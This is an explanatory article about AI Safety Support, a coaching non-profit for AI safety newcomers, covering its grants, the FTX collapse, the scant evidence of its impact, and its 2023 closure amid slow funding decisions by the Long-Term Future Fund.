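# AI Safety Support: its funding, the evidence of its impact, and its closure in 2023

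## What AI Safety Support was and who paid for its coaching

AI Safety Support (AISS) was a small non-profit project that gave free help to people trying to enter AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Linda Linsefors and JJ Hepburn founded it in 2020. Much of the help was one-to-one calls in which a founder talked with a newcomer about what to do next. AISS also offered online events, a newsletter, a chat workspace, a long list of links and health coaching. On 30 July 2023, Hepburn announced that the project was on an "indefinite pause".

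The three publicly known grants for this work total $425,000. The funders announced them between 2021 and mid-2022. Much larger sums passed through AI Safety Support Ltd, the registered Australian charity behind the project ("the charity" from here on). Because the project and the charity share a name, people can easily mistake money meant for other purposes for coaching funds.

### The help on offer

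Linsefors introduced the project in November 2020 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. According to the launch post, the project's web page dated from May of that year, and it became an incorporated association in Australia in October (AI Safety Support, 2020). The post addressed "early career and transitioning researchers" (students and people moving over from other work). Linsefors promised them a better overview of the available careers and admitted that the founders did not have all the answers.

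Anyone could book a call. CivicGraph's *AI Safety Support Ltd* (2026), a profile in an Australian database of organisations, lists "helping instead of vetting" as one of the founders' principles, meaning that people did not have to prove their worth before getting help. A second principle, "same-sidedness", committed the founders to helping anyone who wanted to work on AI safety, whatever they disagreed about. This sets AISS apart from fellowships and grant programmes, which rely heavily on selecting applicants.

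The oldest regular service was the Discussion Day, an online meeting that had run since June 2020. Each one included a talk on ongoing research, an icebreaker and breakout conversations. The founders usually held two a month, one timed for Europe, Africa and the Americas and the other for Asia, the Pacific and Europe. They also kept a shared calendar of every online AI safety event they knew of.

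A mentorship scheme was just starting when Linsefors wrote. The bar for mentors was low. A third-year PhD student or an independent researcher with a few publications qualified. The reasoning was that the field was so young that such people were already more senior than most. Mentees did not have to meet any requirements. Linsefors planned to pair people up in December 2020 and left open whether there would be a second round.

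Andrei Alexandru, who was not one of the founders, had set up the chat workspace, a Slack group for people interested in AI alignment. AISS helped it grow and used it for follow-up discussion, study partners and advice on applying to graduate school. One hope was that students interested in safety would coordinate their applications and end up in the same departments.

In December 2021 AISS began offering free health coaching to anyone working on AI safety, and in January 2023 Hepburn announced a website about training in the field. AISS also offered fiscal sponsorship, an administrative service explained below. In a comment on AI Safety Support's closing announcement, one user thanked Hepburn for the sponsorship, health coaching, newsletter and Slack group, and said they had probably used other things without knowing AISS was behind them. They also singled out the list of links, a directory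 of the field's communities, newsletters and blogs. Linsefors was still updating the directory in December 2024, according to *Lots of Links*.

### The project and the charity

When Hepburn closed the project, he distinguished it from the charity. He wrote that the charity supported several other projects and would continue to, and that the pause should not affect any of them.

The charity acted as a fiscal sponsor for those projects. A small project often has no legal existence, so it cannot easily hold a bank account or sign a contract, and a donor who gives to it gets no tax deduction. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that accepts the grant as its legal recipient, holds the money and pays it out for the project's purposes. The arrangement is common in this area of philanthropy, even among grantmakers. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reminded donors in their report on grants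 by the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), *April 2023*, that the LTFF belongs to EA Funds, itself a sponsored project, and that a gift to the fund is legally a gift to one of two Effective Ventures charities.

AISS used this arrangement itself as well as providing it to others. Its first known grant appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants, mostly of money belonging to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The announcement's table lists separately the organisation each grant is meant to support and the charity that receives it. For AISS, it lists $200,000 from Tallinn, received by Rethink Charity. Other rows follow the same pattern. For example, LessWrong, a discussion site, got $1,055,000 through the Center for Applied Rationality. AISS had used Rethink Charity before,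 since Linsefors's launch post directed American and Canadian donors there if they wanted a tax deduction.

Once the charity began to sponsor others, its accounts no longer showed what the coaching cost. CivicGraph, drawing on the Australian charity register, puts its revenue at $154,000 in 2021, $3.0 million in 2022 and $5.7 million in 2023 (presumably in Australian dollars, whereas the grants to AISS were in US dollars). According to CivicGraph's (2026) foundation profile, the charity paid out most of this in grants, $2.1 million in 2022 and $4.7 million in 2023, nearly all of it overseas. At the end of the 2022 financial year it held $1.3 million in assets but had slightly more in liabilities, which is roughly what one would expect of a body looking after other people's grants. Some of the money it held for others came from Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, and should not be counted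 as funding for the coaching.

### The known grants

| Date | Funder | Amount | Stated purpose | Receiving entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | SFF (Jaan Tallinn's money) | $200,000 | General support | Rethink Charity |
| July 2021 | LTFF | $25,000 | Six months' salary for Hepburn, to continue one-to-one support and "transition" AISS | AISS Inc |
| 2022, by about July | Future Fund | $200,000 | Not established | Not established |
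| **Total** | | **$425,000** | | |

The SFF and LTFF entries come from the funders' own announcements. SFF's announcement lists recommended grants, and SFF warned that a few might not go ahead if they proved too awkward to complete. AISS evidently did get its grant, because Hepburn later wrote that it had received money from both funders. The evidence for the grant from the Future Fund, the grant programme of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, is second-hand. It comes from the EA Forum wiki entry *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*, which cites the fund's own list of grants and investments.

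The LTFF's row lists "AISS Inc". Australian incorporated associations put "Inc" after their names, so the grant presumably went to the October 2020 association and not to the company with "Ltd" in its name. The grant announcements do not explain how the two were related.

The timing of the first two grants is odder. SFF recommended $200,000 in the first half of 2021, yet in July 2021 Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) reported that AISS had "an unclear future" and that Hepburn expected to need a day job if the LTFF turned him down. Perhaps Tallinn's money had not yet arrived, or perhaps the doubt was about who would run the project more than about money. The word "transition" in the grant's purpose weakly supports the second explanation.

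These two funders were also not fully independent of each other. In the same SFF round, Tallinn gave $675,000 to the LTFF, which acknowledged the gift in the report that announced Hepburn's salary. Oliver Habryka was both a recommender for SFF and a manager of the LTFF, though another manager, Evan Hubinger, wrote up the grant to AISS. In 2021, the project therefore depended on a small group of people, and one rich donor was behind much of its funding.

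The table is certainly incomplete for the period before 2021. In her launch post, Linsefors asked for regular gifts through Patreon and Ko-fi, two websites for small donations, and mentioned a "large-ish donation" that had been held up for an unknown time. She gave neither the donor nor the amount, and it is not clear whether the money came. Small gifts probably never added up to much, since the charity as a whole recorded $896 in donations in 2023.

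AISS's funding after July 2022 is harder to trace, because the wiki's tally stops there. AISS could have received an unlisted LTFF grant, since the fund had made public reports optional, and 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, chose not to be listed for January 2022 to April 2023. There is no evidence that AISS was one of them. Still, $425,000 is best read as a minimum for what donors awarded, and how much of it AISS received depends on the Future Fund.

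### Living from one grant to the next

AISS had no income besides grants, so when a grant ended, the salary it funded ended too. It could hardly charge the people it helped, because most were students who earned little or nothing. By November 2020 both founders were spending most of their working time on the project, one since April and the other since June, and Linsefors wrote that they could not do this while holding other jobs.

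Funding could be short-term. The LTFF grant was $25,000 for six months, an annual rate of $50,000, and was partly meant to give Hepburn time to think about what to do next. A person can keep taking calls on six months' pay, but hiring someone or promising a mentor that the scheme will exist next year is much harder. The two grants of $200,000 made planning easier, but both were one-off awards with no known promise of renewal.

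SFF ran two rounds a year, and Hepburn recalled applying, being rejected and applying again in the next round. He thought he had probably applied to SFF more often than to the LTFF, mainly because SFF had deadlines and the LTFF took applications at any time. He also recalled that SFF had funded him in one round and turned him down in a later one. When he saw the new projects that had been funded instead, he thought it fair enough that there was no money left for him.

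Hepburn gave no dates for these rejections and did not say which of his projects each one concerned, so they may not all have been for AISS. When a funder holds two rounds a year, a rejected applicant waits about six months for the next chance, which is as long as the LTFF grant lasted. A project can therefore run out of money between decisions even if the funder has good reasons for each one.

### The FTX collapse

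The Future Fund was the newest of the three funders and spent by far the fastest. It opened in February 2022 and by June reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 in artificial intelligence worth $20 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). The fund also gave outsiders, called "regrantors", their own budgets for making grants, and it listed those awards on a separate page. The wiki's footnote for AISS cites the main list, so the grant probably came from the fund's staff or from its open call, in which it accepted 4% of more than 1,700 applications.

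According to the edit history of the EA Forum entry, an editor added the Future Fund's $200,000 award while the text still read "As of June 2022", and later changed the month to July. The award was therefore public by about the middle of 2022, some months before FTX failed.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the Future Fund's team resigned the same day. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023) relayed a Reuters report that the collapse had left some researchers without money they had been promised, while others were trying to repay grants before a court could order them to.

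No published source shows whether the Future Fund paid AISS the full $200,000, or whether anyone asked for it back. Full payment is plausible because several months passed between the award and the bankruptcy, but funders sometimes pay in instalments. When Hepburn explained the closure, he mentioned a long wait for the LTFF but not FTX. He also left out the Future Fund when he named AISS's past funders, though that may mean nothing, since he was writing about how the other two treated applicants.

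The risk of repayment has shrunk. In a bankruptcy, the estate can try to recover money that the failed company gave away beforehand, which is called a clawback. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post on the EA Forum, gave the deadline for such claims as November 2024 and said that grantees the estate had not sued by then should be safe, unless they had signed an agreement to extend the time. A grantee in New Zealand replied that recipients outside the United States might face longer limits under their own countries' laws, six years in New Zealand's case, but suspected that the danger was more hypothetical than real. Another commenter doubted that foreign limits applied at all. The question could matter for AISS because it was an Australian project. A late claim would presumably fall on the legal entity that took the money, but it is not known which entity that was.

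Whatever happened to its $200,000 grant, AISS had lost a funder that could have renewed it, and the LTFF, where it applied next, was also short of money. At the end of 2022 the LTFF raised its funding bar, the expected value below which it rejects an application, because less money was available for projects like those it supported. It estimated that 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would have fallen below the new bar. Habryka wrote in the same report that a "pretty enormous number of good projects" could no longer afford the stipends they had paid before.

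## What evidence there was of its impact

Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of what AISS achieved. The EA Forum entry on the project lists ten posts, including announcements, advice for newcomers and the closing notice, but none is a review of how the people AISS coached fared. Unless Hepburn gave the funders private figures, they had to rely on their opinion of him and his project.

### What the coaching was meant to change

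The interviewer's notes in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, published by December 2021, describe how Hepburn worked. He tried to figure out who should talk to whom and introduced them, because many newcomers were too afraid of rejection to approach a possible mentor themselves. Afterwards he checked whether they had done what they planned. He used to tell people to apply to the LTFF, but they kept putting it off, so he began telling them to draft an application, which at least got them to read the form.

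This was based on a theory about why good people get turned away. In *Uncommon career advice*, Hepburn wrote that applicants nearly always fail because they have not demonstrated the required abilities, even though they may well have them. He had seen this when he talked to applicants for a job he had advertised, including some he had rejected. An applicant might mention belonging to a group that they had in fact founded.

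If Hepburn was right, one conversation could help a capable person who writes poor applications a lot. But the benefit would be hard for outsiders to detect, because that person might have learned the same lesson after two more rejections.

According to the interview, Hepburn met about two new people a week, mostly early-career researchers. This is the only known figure for how much coaching took place. At that pace, he would have met 52 people in the six months that the LTFF paid for, at about $480 each. The cost per call would be lower, since he followed up with people.

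A less generous calculation counts all $425,000 of the known grants as the cost of the coaching calls. At two people a week from the start of 2021 to the closure in July 2023, Hepburn would have coached about 270 people, at roughly $1,600 each. That figure is too high if the Future Fund never paid in full, and it also includes the cost of the newsletter, events and health coaching. But it leaves out any grants that are not publicly known, and it assumes that Hepburn kept up the same pace throughout.

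### Hubinger's opinion of Hepburn

Hubinger explained the LTFF's grant in the 2021 report by Bergal and colleagues. He wrote that Hepburn was "currently doing good work" and that he would be disappointed if Hepburn took a day job. He called Hepburn "clearly motivated, competent, and aligned", but had no strong view on what Hepburn should be doing and thought other operations roles would also suit him. The grant was meant to support Hepburn whatever happened to AISS.

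All of this could be true even if the coaching changed nobody's career. Hubinger gave no count of people helped and no example of someone who had entered the field. Another manager, Adam Gleave, was more specific in the same report when he assessed Joe Collman, an independent researcher the fund had already supported twice. Gleave named a problem Collman had discovered, worried about his "limited tangible research output" and said concrete output would count for more at the next renewal.

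Hubinger's opinion still carries some weight. He was an alignment researcher who, by the time of the pipeline interviews, was mentoring 14 newcomers, so he knew what they tended to lack. The LTFF let grantees see its write-ups before publication, which might have softened any criticism, but he was blunt about other grants in the report. He described one, for a part-time PhD, as "quite marginal", and admitted that his case for another was weak.

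The same report suggests how little the coaching had to achieve to be worth the LTFF's money. Hubinger approved $27,645 for a master's degree for Andrei Alexandru, the founder of the Slack group, and said he was generally in favour of such grants. He saw a reasonable chance that Alexandru would end up in a position to do good work. By that standard, Hepburn's six months would have paid off if about one in fifty of the people he met had entered the field because of him and been as promising as Alexandru. (Somebody would still have had to pay for that person's training.) A grantmaker could reasonably bet on that rate without asking for data, but couldn't be sure of it.

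### How SFF arrived at $200,000

SFF's grant was eight times larger. SFF decided on it using a numerical procedure, the S-process, but the numbers that go into the procedure are also opinions, so the grant is not a measurement of impact.

Six recommenders took part in the round that funded AISS. For each application, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good they think each further dollar would do. The curve cannot rise, because applicants are assumed to spend their first dollars on whatever matters most. The recommenders then discuss the applications and revise their curves. The funder also draws curves, showing how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar. A simulation uses both sets of curves to calculate grant amounts, which the funder can adjust.

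In this invented and much simplified example, two recommenders, Ana and Ben, are considering a coaching project and a research group. The numbers are the value each recommender puts on a dollar within each successive $50,000.

| Block of $50,000 | Coaching, Ana | Coaching, Ben | Research, Ana | Research, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Second | 6 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

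Suppose the funder trusts Ana and Ben equally and lets them take turns directing $50,000 at a time, up to $100,000 each. Ana puts her first $50,000 into coaching, which she values at 10, and Ben puts his into research, which he values at 8. On her second turn, Ana values another $50,000 for coaching at 6 and another $50,000 for research at 4, so she chooses coaching again. Ben chooses research again, which he now values at 7. Each project ends up with $100,000, although Ben thinks the coaching is nearly worthless.

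If the funder had averaged the two opinions instead, coaching would have scored 5.5 for its first block and 3 for its second, and research would have scored 6.5, 5.5 and 4.5. The four highest-scoring blocks would have been three for research and one for coaching, so the coaching project would have received only $50,000.

When the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced the 2021 grants, it wrote that its system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. AISS's $200,000 grant therefore suggests that someone Tallinn trusted thought highly of it, but the other recommenders may have been indifferent. Any of the six could have vetoed the official endorsement, but none did, since AISS is on the endorsed list.

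The size of the grant is weak evidence of AISS's merit. It was the median of the 27 grants that SFF listed for Tallinn, but a project with two founders runs out of good uses for money sooner than a large organisation does. Probably nobody investigated AISS for long, since it received about 2% of Tallinn's money in that round. A recommender in an S-process round that allocated $9.6 million described four hours-long meetings and many more hours of reading, but still felt that such a sum deserved far more time.

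### The survey of newcomers' needs

In early 2021, AISS ran its AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey, which asked people what was keeping them from working on AI safety and what would help. Linsefors later wrote in a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* that AISS had spread the survey as widely as it could and that most respondents had no earlier contact with AISS. Based on when the responses arrived, she thought about half came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. The sample therefore leaned towards people already interested in AI safety.

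The total number of respondents is unknown. The analysis reports 120 answers to "What would help you?", 89 from people in industry and 31 from academics, and 65 answers to a question about missing information. Academics were more likely to want reading lists, overviews of the field and project ideas. People in industry were more interested in jobs, internships, fellowships and ways to signal their ability to employers. They also worried more about funding than academics, which surprised the analyst. These differences are only a rough guide, because even a random sample of 31 academics would have a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points either way.

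The survey also invited people to write a wish list, and Linsefors emailed her replies to those who had left an address. She could answer some wishes with a link, such as those for a reading list, a searchable database of papers or an online course with quizzes. She offered personal advice to people who asked how to get into the field or how an economist might contribute. AISS could do little for those who wanted to give up their day jobs, or to have decent pay and job security. Linsefors suggested some funders, and a place in Blackpool that offered free housing and food. She told the person who wanted security that junior researchers do not get it, and suggested earning money in a better-paid career first.

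Linsefors recalled that a substantial share of respondents had wanted help that already existed but that they didn't know about. She could no longer remember the figure but put it somewhere between 20% and 70%. Even 20% would support AISS's basic idea that newcomers lacked a guide to existing help. But the project's list of links might have served many of them just as well as a call, at almost no cost per person.

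She never analysed the data herself, because she had to leave AISS a few months after the survey. The circumstances were bad, but she blamed nobody working there. She therefore left around the middle of 2021, when Hubinger described the organisation's future as unclear, which makes it more likely that he was unsure who would run it.

### What users said

Commenters responded warmly when Hepburn announced the closure. One called AISS "a remarkably active in-the-trenches group" and thought it had mattered most to people without close connections to the field's inner circles. Another called it beloved and valuable and asked why it had closed.

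The comments on the farewell post were unlikely to include criticism, because people who had found a call useless had probably stopped following the project, and any who still followed it were unlikely to complain to a founder who was closing it. There were also only 17 comments, including some of Hepburn's own replies. None of them describes a career decision that a coaching call changed. Even the user who thanked Hepburn for the longest list of services did not mention career coaching. The most specific loss was reported by a commenter who had hoped that AISS would sponsor a British work visa, which it had not yet done, and who said that the closure might affect their decision to move.

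Praise from before the closure is slightly better evidence, because it wasn't part of a farewell. In a discussion of how a programmer might enter AI safety, someone outside the field recommended AISS because of "some excellent advice" they had recently received. The *AI safety starter pack*, a beginners' guide, recommended AISS's one-to-one coaching, newsletter and other services. It also thanked Hepburn in its acknowledgements, so the recommendation did not come from an outsider. Still, both recommendations suggest that AISS had a good reputation among people who advised newcomers.

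### What an evaluation would have needed

BlueDot Impact, a comparable project that runs courses on AI safety, did follow up its users. It used applications, CVs and LinkedIn profiles to compare the careers of people on its 2022 alignment course before and after they took it. It had offered places to 342 of 450 applicants, at a cost of roughly £440 per student. Of those 342, 18 were working on AI safety more or less full-time at the start, and 123 were by the time of the study.

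The course's cost-effectiveness depends on how many of the extra 105 people would have entered the field anyway. If all of them count, the cost was about £1,430 each. But 85 already wanted to work in AI safety when they applied, and BlueDot claimed only to have sped up their progress. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believed that most of them would not be in the field without the course. If only those 20 count, the cost was about £7,500 each.

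For AISS, even the first step is missing, because there is no public list of what its users were doing before their first call and a year or two later. The second step, finding a comparison group, would have been harder. BlueDot turned away 108 applicants, whose careers could serve as a rough comparison, but AISS helped anyone who asked. It could have compared people who booked calls with survey respondents who did not, but those who booked were probably already more determined, and some would have done better than the others even without help.

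The usual remedy is to choose at random who gets help first, but AISS was too small for that. Suppose that 20% of newcomers enter the field without coaching and 30% with it, which would be a very large effect for a few conversations. A trial would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At two new people a week, AISS would have needed more than five years to recruit both groups, but it lasted only three years.

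Hepburn could have gathered evidence more cheaply by asking people before the first call what they planned to do next, then asking when he followed up whether their plans had changed and why. People are not very good at judging what they would have done otherwise, but a hundred such answers a year would have given the LTFF something besides Hepburn's reputation to judge against its higher funding bar.

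## Why the project stopped in 2023

AISS ran out of money while waiting for the LTFF to decide on a new grant. Hepburn kept waiting after that, and learned that the LTFF was also short of funds only after he had announced the closure. He gave burnout and lack of money as reasons for closing, and said that his experience as an applicant had a lot to do with the decision.

### From the application to the announcement

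Hepburn never published the dates when he applied or when the money ran out. He was still announcing new services in January 2023, so the money probably ran out in the following six months. AISS then stopped work without public notice. In his announcement on 30 July, Hepburn wrote that the project had already been on pause "for a while now". He kept the post short because he expected never to finish a longer explanation. He called the closure a pause in case AISS reopened one day, possibly under someone else.

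A few days later he found out that the LTFF had not answered him because it was low on money. Judging by its publications, the fund probably did not tell the public how little money it had until just after AISS had closed. The report by Bergal and colleagues put its reserves on 3 July 2023 at $992,870.53, slightly less than it had been spending each month that spring. But the report also mentions a plan to make the fund more independent of Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45% of its money in 2022, and the post describing that plan came out in about August. In that post, *EA Funds organisational update*, calebp (Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds) explained that Open Philanthropy would stop giving the LTFF a fixed grant. For six months it would instead add $2 to every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. Parikh expected the fund to take in about $360,000 a month this way, when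 it could have spent $1 million a month on projects it considered good enough.

### Burnout and lack of money

In the announcement, Hepburn wrote that lack of funding was only part of the reason and that he did not want offers of money. When a commenter asked what the other factors were, another replied that, as far as they knew, the closure was "100% because of lack of funding", but that a project cannot easily restart once its unpaid staff have moved on.

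When someone asked whether he had burnt out or run out of funds, Hepburn said both. He had turned down offers in advance because, even with full funding, he would not have wanted to be running AISS the next time it needed a grant. Someone else asked whether he had tried Manifund, another source of grants, and he replied that funding wouldn't help at that point.

The commenter and Hepburn disagree less than they seem to, because lack of money stopped the work and burnout kept Hepburn from restarting it. The waiting also contributed to the burnout. He later described losing a lot of sleep over a decision that someone on the other side of the planet had to make. He worried about when to send another reminder, because he didn't want to seem pushy to the person who would decide whether he kept his job. Looking back, he thought he had given up some time before he realised it.

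Hepburn was more direct about the LTFF in a comment on Parikh's post, where he called his experience with EA Funds "a significant part" of his decision to shut AISS down. calebp replied that he was sorry, invited feedback and said he had also sent an email. In a later discussion, Hepburn wrote that not wanting to be an applicant again was a core part of the decision.

Hepburn may also have wanted to do something else. One of the people who thanked him in July was already excited about his new project, Ashgro. But he did not give this as a reason, and without a salary he would have had to find other work anyway.

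### The donor who was waiting for the LTFF

A few weeks before he learned of the LTFF's shortage, Hepburn had been talking to someone rich enough to pay for AISS for a year. According to him, this person hesitated mainly because the LTFF had not decided. The donor assumed that the fund had plenty of money and was delaying because its managers knew of some problem with AISS. Hepburn could not correct this, because he didn't know the reason for the delay either. If he had known, he wrote, he could have told the donor and eased both his own funding problem and the LTFF's.

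The donor's reasoning was sensible given that assumption. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose a donor thinks the LTFF is equally likely to have serious doubts about a project or none. Suppose also that when the fund has enough money, it takes this long to decide on 60% of the projects it doubts but only 20% of those it likes. The long silence should then raise the donor's estimate of the chance of serious doubts from 50% to 75%. But if the fund is short of money and keeps 60% of the projects it likes waiting as well, the donor learns nothing from the silence, and the estimate should stay at 50%. An outsider had little reason to suspect a shortage, since the LTFF had been spending about $1 million a month from March to May.

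All of this is Hepburn's account. He didn't name the donor, who has not told the story publicly. The donor might have said no in any case, because people who don't want to give money find it convenient to say they are waiting for somebody else's decision.

The LTFF has not published its own account of AISS's application, but its managers described how they handled applications in general. Bergal and colleagues wrote that they had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of grants above their funding bar. In a September 2023 question-and-answer thread, fund manager Linch Zhang said that the fund was holding applications that cleared its old bar but not its new one while it waited for money. He added that he was prioritizing fundraising and public communication over replying quickly to applicants.

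Hepburn concluded that AISS must have been above the normal bar, because otherwise the LTFF would already have rejected it. That is plausible, but the LTFF may not have finished assessing AISS. It was receiving 90 applications a month in 2023, up from 35 in late 2021, and had the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff. If the application was on hold, the managers thought AISS worth funding but did not rank it among their best options. In that case, the donor was right that the LTFF was less than enthusiastic, though there was no hidden problem.

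Zhang also said that the fund tried to refer applications on hold to other grantmakers. It reported few referrals: two in the 16 months to April 2023 and at least two in the next 11 months. AISS had already found a possible donor and needed only a short message saying that the LTFF had not rejected it and was waiting for money.

By July, Hepburn did not want to apply for funding again, so a year's funding would not have kept him in the job for long. But it could have paid for a search for a successor.

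### What other applicants experienced

The LTFF reported a median response time of 29 days for January 2022 to April 2023. This is consistent with Hepburn's account, because half of the applicants waited longer than the median, and some waited much longer. Zhang estimated in the September thread that the median was about a month and the average about two, which would mean that the slower half waited about three months or more on average. The fund presumably calculated these figures from applications it had answered, which would leave out anyone still waiting, as Hepburn was.

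Some commenters in that thread were as unhappy as he was. Ryan Carey pointed out that the LTFF still promised on its website to answer within eight weeks, and that applicants sometimes had to send several reminders after that. He thought that if the fund couldn't manage the basics, donors should look elsewhere for an alternative to Open Philanthropy. Zhang called this "very fair". Parikh disagreed, because he had heard similar complaints about every other established funder in effective altruism. The LTFF had assessed more than 1,000 applications in 16 months with mostly part-time staff while dealing with the consequences of FTX's collapse.

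One defender of the fund, who had raised money for traditional charities, guessed that two months was faster than 80% of foundations, which typically took three to six months. But a large charity can live on its reserves while it waits, and AISS had none. Another defender, who worked for the fund, blamed a roughly fivefold increase in volume over one to two years. The LTFF's published figures show a smaller increase, about two and a half times between late 2021 and early 2023, which is still a lot for a small team.

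The fund's accounts clearly show the shortage. The figures for the second period in this table come from a report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid out | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Paid out per month | $0.76 million | $0.49 million |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Average grant | about $37,000 | about $38,000 |
| Acceptance rate, including desk rejections | 37.4% | 19.3% |
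| Acceptance rate, excluding desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |

(A desk rejection is one that the fund makes without a full assessment.) The average grant hardly changed, so the LTFF saved money by making fewer grants. A typical application had a much worse chance in the second period, though the fund was not overwhelmed by new ones. It decided on about 75 applications a month, almost exactly the average number it had received each month in the first period.

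AISS's chances were probably getting worse as it waited. According to Zhang and colleagues, the fund raised its bar several more times because it was short of cash, and the bar peaked around September 2023. A project that was just good enough in the spring might therefore have been rejected in September. The bar fell back to about its early 2023 level after the matched donations came in, but that was too late to help AISS.

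### How Hepburn would have run a fund

Hepburn minded the uncertainty more than the delay. He wrote that getting an answer after 35 days when he had expected one within 30 was worse than getting one after 85 days when he had expected one within 90. He thought publishing average waiting times made matters worse. Someone who is told that the typical wait is 30 days still does not know on day 35 whether to send a reminder.

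Hepburn mainly proposed collecting applications and donations in the same fixed rounds. Both would open on day 1 and close on, say, day 90. The fund would then know how much money it had and who wanted it, and could rank the applicants against each other without a funding bar. It would promise decisions by an "embarrassingly achievable" date. Afterwards it would publish how much the applicants had asked for and how much it had granted. Hepburn hoped that rejected applicants who knew that a shortage of money was the problem would help to raise more.

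Such a system would have helped AISS, because the donor would have known when to expect a decision and could have seen that good projects were going unfunded. One commenter agreed that EA Funds should have gone back to fixed rounds once money became scarce. But another, who evidently worked for the LTFF, replied that many of its most valuable grants needed a very quick answer, and that some applications took far longer to assess than others. In a fixed round, the easy ones would wait for no reason, and the fund would have to reject promising ones that it could not assess in time.

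Hepburn acknowledged that quick decisions had sometimes helped him, but he thought separate funds should handle urgent cases and long investigations. He thought the LTFF struggled because it offered everything through one application form and so could not tell anyone clearly what to expect.

A funding round can also have a fast track, as Lightspeed Grants did in 2023. Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka runs, held the round using the S-process. Hepburn thought this an odd choice for something meant to be fast, but Habryka replied that Hepburn had misunderstood it. Alongside the main round, a large group of people could each make quick grants on their own authority, and every applicant heard within two weeks whether they would get one. Habryka explained in *Launching Lightspeed Grants* that these people used balances they already held in SFF's "speculation grants" programme, which he considered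 the best option for anyone who needed money quickly. Hepburn thought Lightspeed had decided later than planned but had kept applicants much better informed than the LTFF had.

Habryka wanted to see the round run again, but said that it had taken about eight months of staff time, much of it his own, plus $20,000 honorariums for five evaluators. He would need around $500,000 a year to continue. That is 5% of the roughly $10 million that the round distributed, which seems reasonable for a grantmaker, but it would still need a funder. Parikh put the overheads of EA Funds at under 4%, but some of its managers were volunteers employed by Open Philanthropy.

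Hepburn also asked grantmakers to set themselves hard deadlines. If he ever applied for a grant again, he would set his own deadline and withdraw the application the day after it passed, so that he could at least make other plans. This may not have persuaded the hesitant donor, who might have taken a withdrawn application as another bad sign.

Hepburn also thought that funders should treat renewals differently from first grants. He knew someone who had worked on a project for a year with a grant and then failed to get another. He wrote that it felt to them like being fired by a manager they had never met. Some notice or a final payment would make this less brutal. Giving existing projects priority is harder to defend when money is short, because new projects would lose out, and Hepburn had accepted that SFF was right to prefer some excellent new projects to his.

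Finally, he asked funders to pay for a project in full or reject it, because an underfunded project may well fail and then look like a bad idea. But one applicant, a volunteer organiser, had told Parikh that 30% of a budget was much better than nothing. Parikh said that the fund did adjust budgets, but worried that applicants would feel unable to turn down a bad offer.

### Whether the LTFF did more harm than good

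In the same discussion, Hepburn wrote that he had mostly thought the LTFF was better than nothing but was starting to think it was "a net harm". Someone asked how that could be true when nobody had to apply.

Hepburn replied that people choosing not to apply was a big part of the problem. He had heard from people who received a grant but hated the process and never applied again, to the LTFF or to anyone else. This ended projects the fund had thought worth supporting. Others heard such stories privately and never applied at all. Some potential donors knew more unhappy applicants than happy ones and didn't want to give to the fund.

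A rejection could also mislead people other than the applicants. In Hepburn's example, the LTFF rejects project A because a better version might come along. Someone who could build that better version hears that A was rejected, assumes that funders do not want this kind of project, and gives up. AISS's donor made a similar mistake about a decision that the LTFF had not made.

A fund could plausibly do harm in these ways, but Hepburn could not know how common they were. He admitted that he had heard many more bad stories since he announced AISS's closure. People with a grievance knew that he would sympathise, while people who got their money on time had no reason to write to him. Hundreds of projects received grants in this period, and the harm would have to outweigh whatever good they did for the funding to have been harmful overall.

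He did not really seem to believe that it did. He wrote that the answer to whether the LTFF should shut down is always no, because it clearly does good that nobody else is trying to do. His more considered complaint was that nobody would design such a fund from scratch, and that its existence discouraged others from setting up a better one.

### The LTFF's closure in 2026

The LTFF's managers decided to close it in 2026, and one of them explained why in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. When the fund started in 2017, few others made grants in AI safety, but several grantmakers had since set up large programmes for research, policy and people changing careers. This weakens Hepburn's claim that the LTFF kept other funders out, because they arrived while it was still open, though it may have delayed them.

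The managers also had other work that they thought more valuable, and the writer doubted that full-time grantmakers could stay close enough to research to spot neglected ideas. Another reason was friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. Some of the grants the writer was most excited about, such as those to individuals, companies or projects close to political advocacy, carried legal or reputational risks for the centre. The writer had begun to avoid grants that would cause it trouble, and no longer wanted to work that way.

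None of these reasons concerns slow decisions or unhappy applicants, and nothing suggests that AISS's case played a part.

About $3.7 million was left. The managers set aside a quarter for a new Transformative AI Fund under Lowe Lundin, which accepts applications at any time and makes small grants to individuals and young organisations. They gave it a new name so that it would not inherit a reputation its team had not earned. They kept control of the other three quarters and planned to distribute most of it through Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new platform. The platform uses the S-process and holds a round about every three months. With applicants' permission, the managers passed on almost all the LTFF's applications to it, and they promised an answer to everyone still waiting.

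## What happened to the charity and its services afterwards

After Hepburn closed the coaching project, donors continued to give millions of dollars to the AI Safety Support charity, which held the money for research and training programmes that other people ran. None of the known grants was for coaching. Most of AISS's own services either continued or had a rough substitute, but AISS does not seem to have formally handed any of them to another organisation.

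### Open Philanthropy's grants

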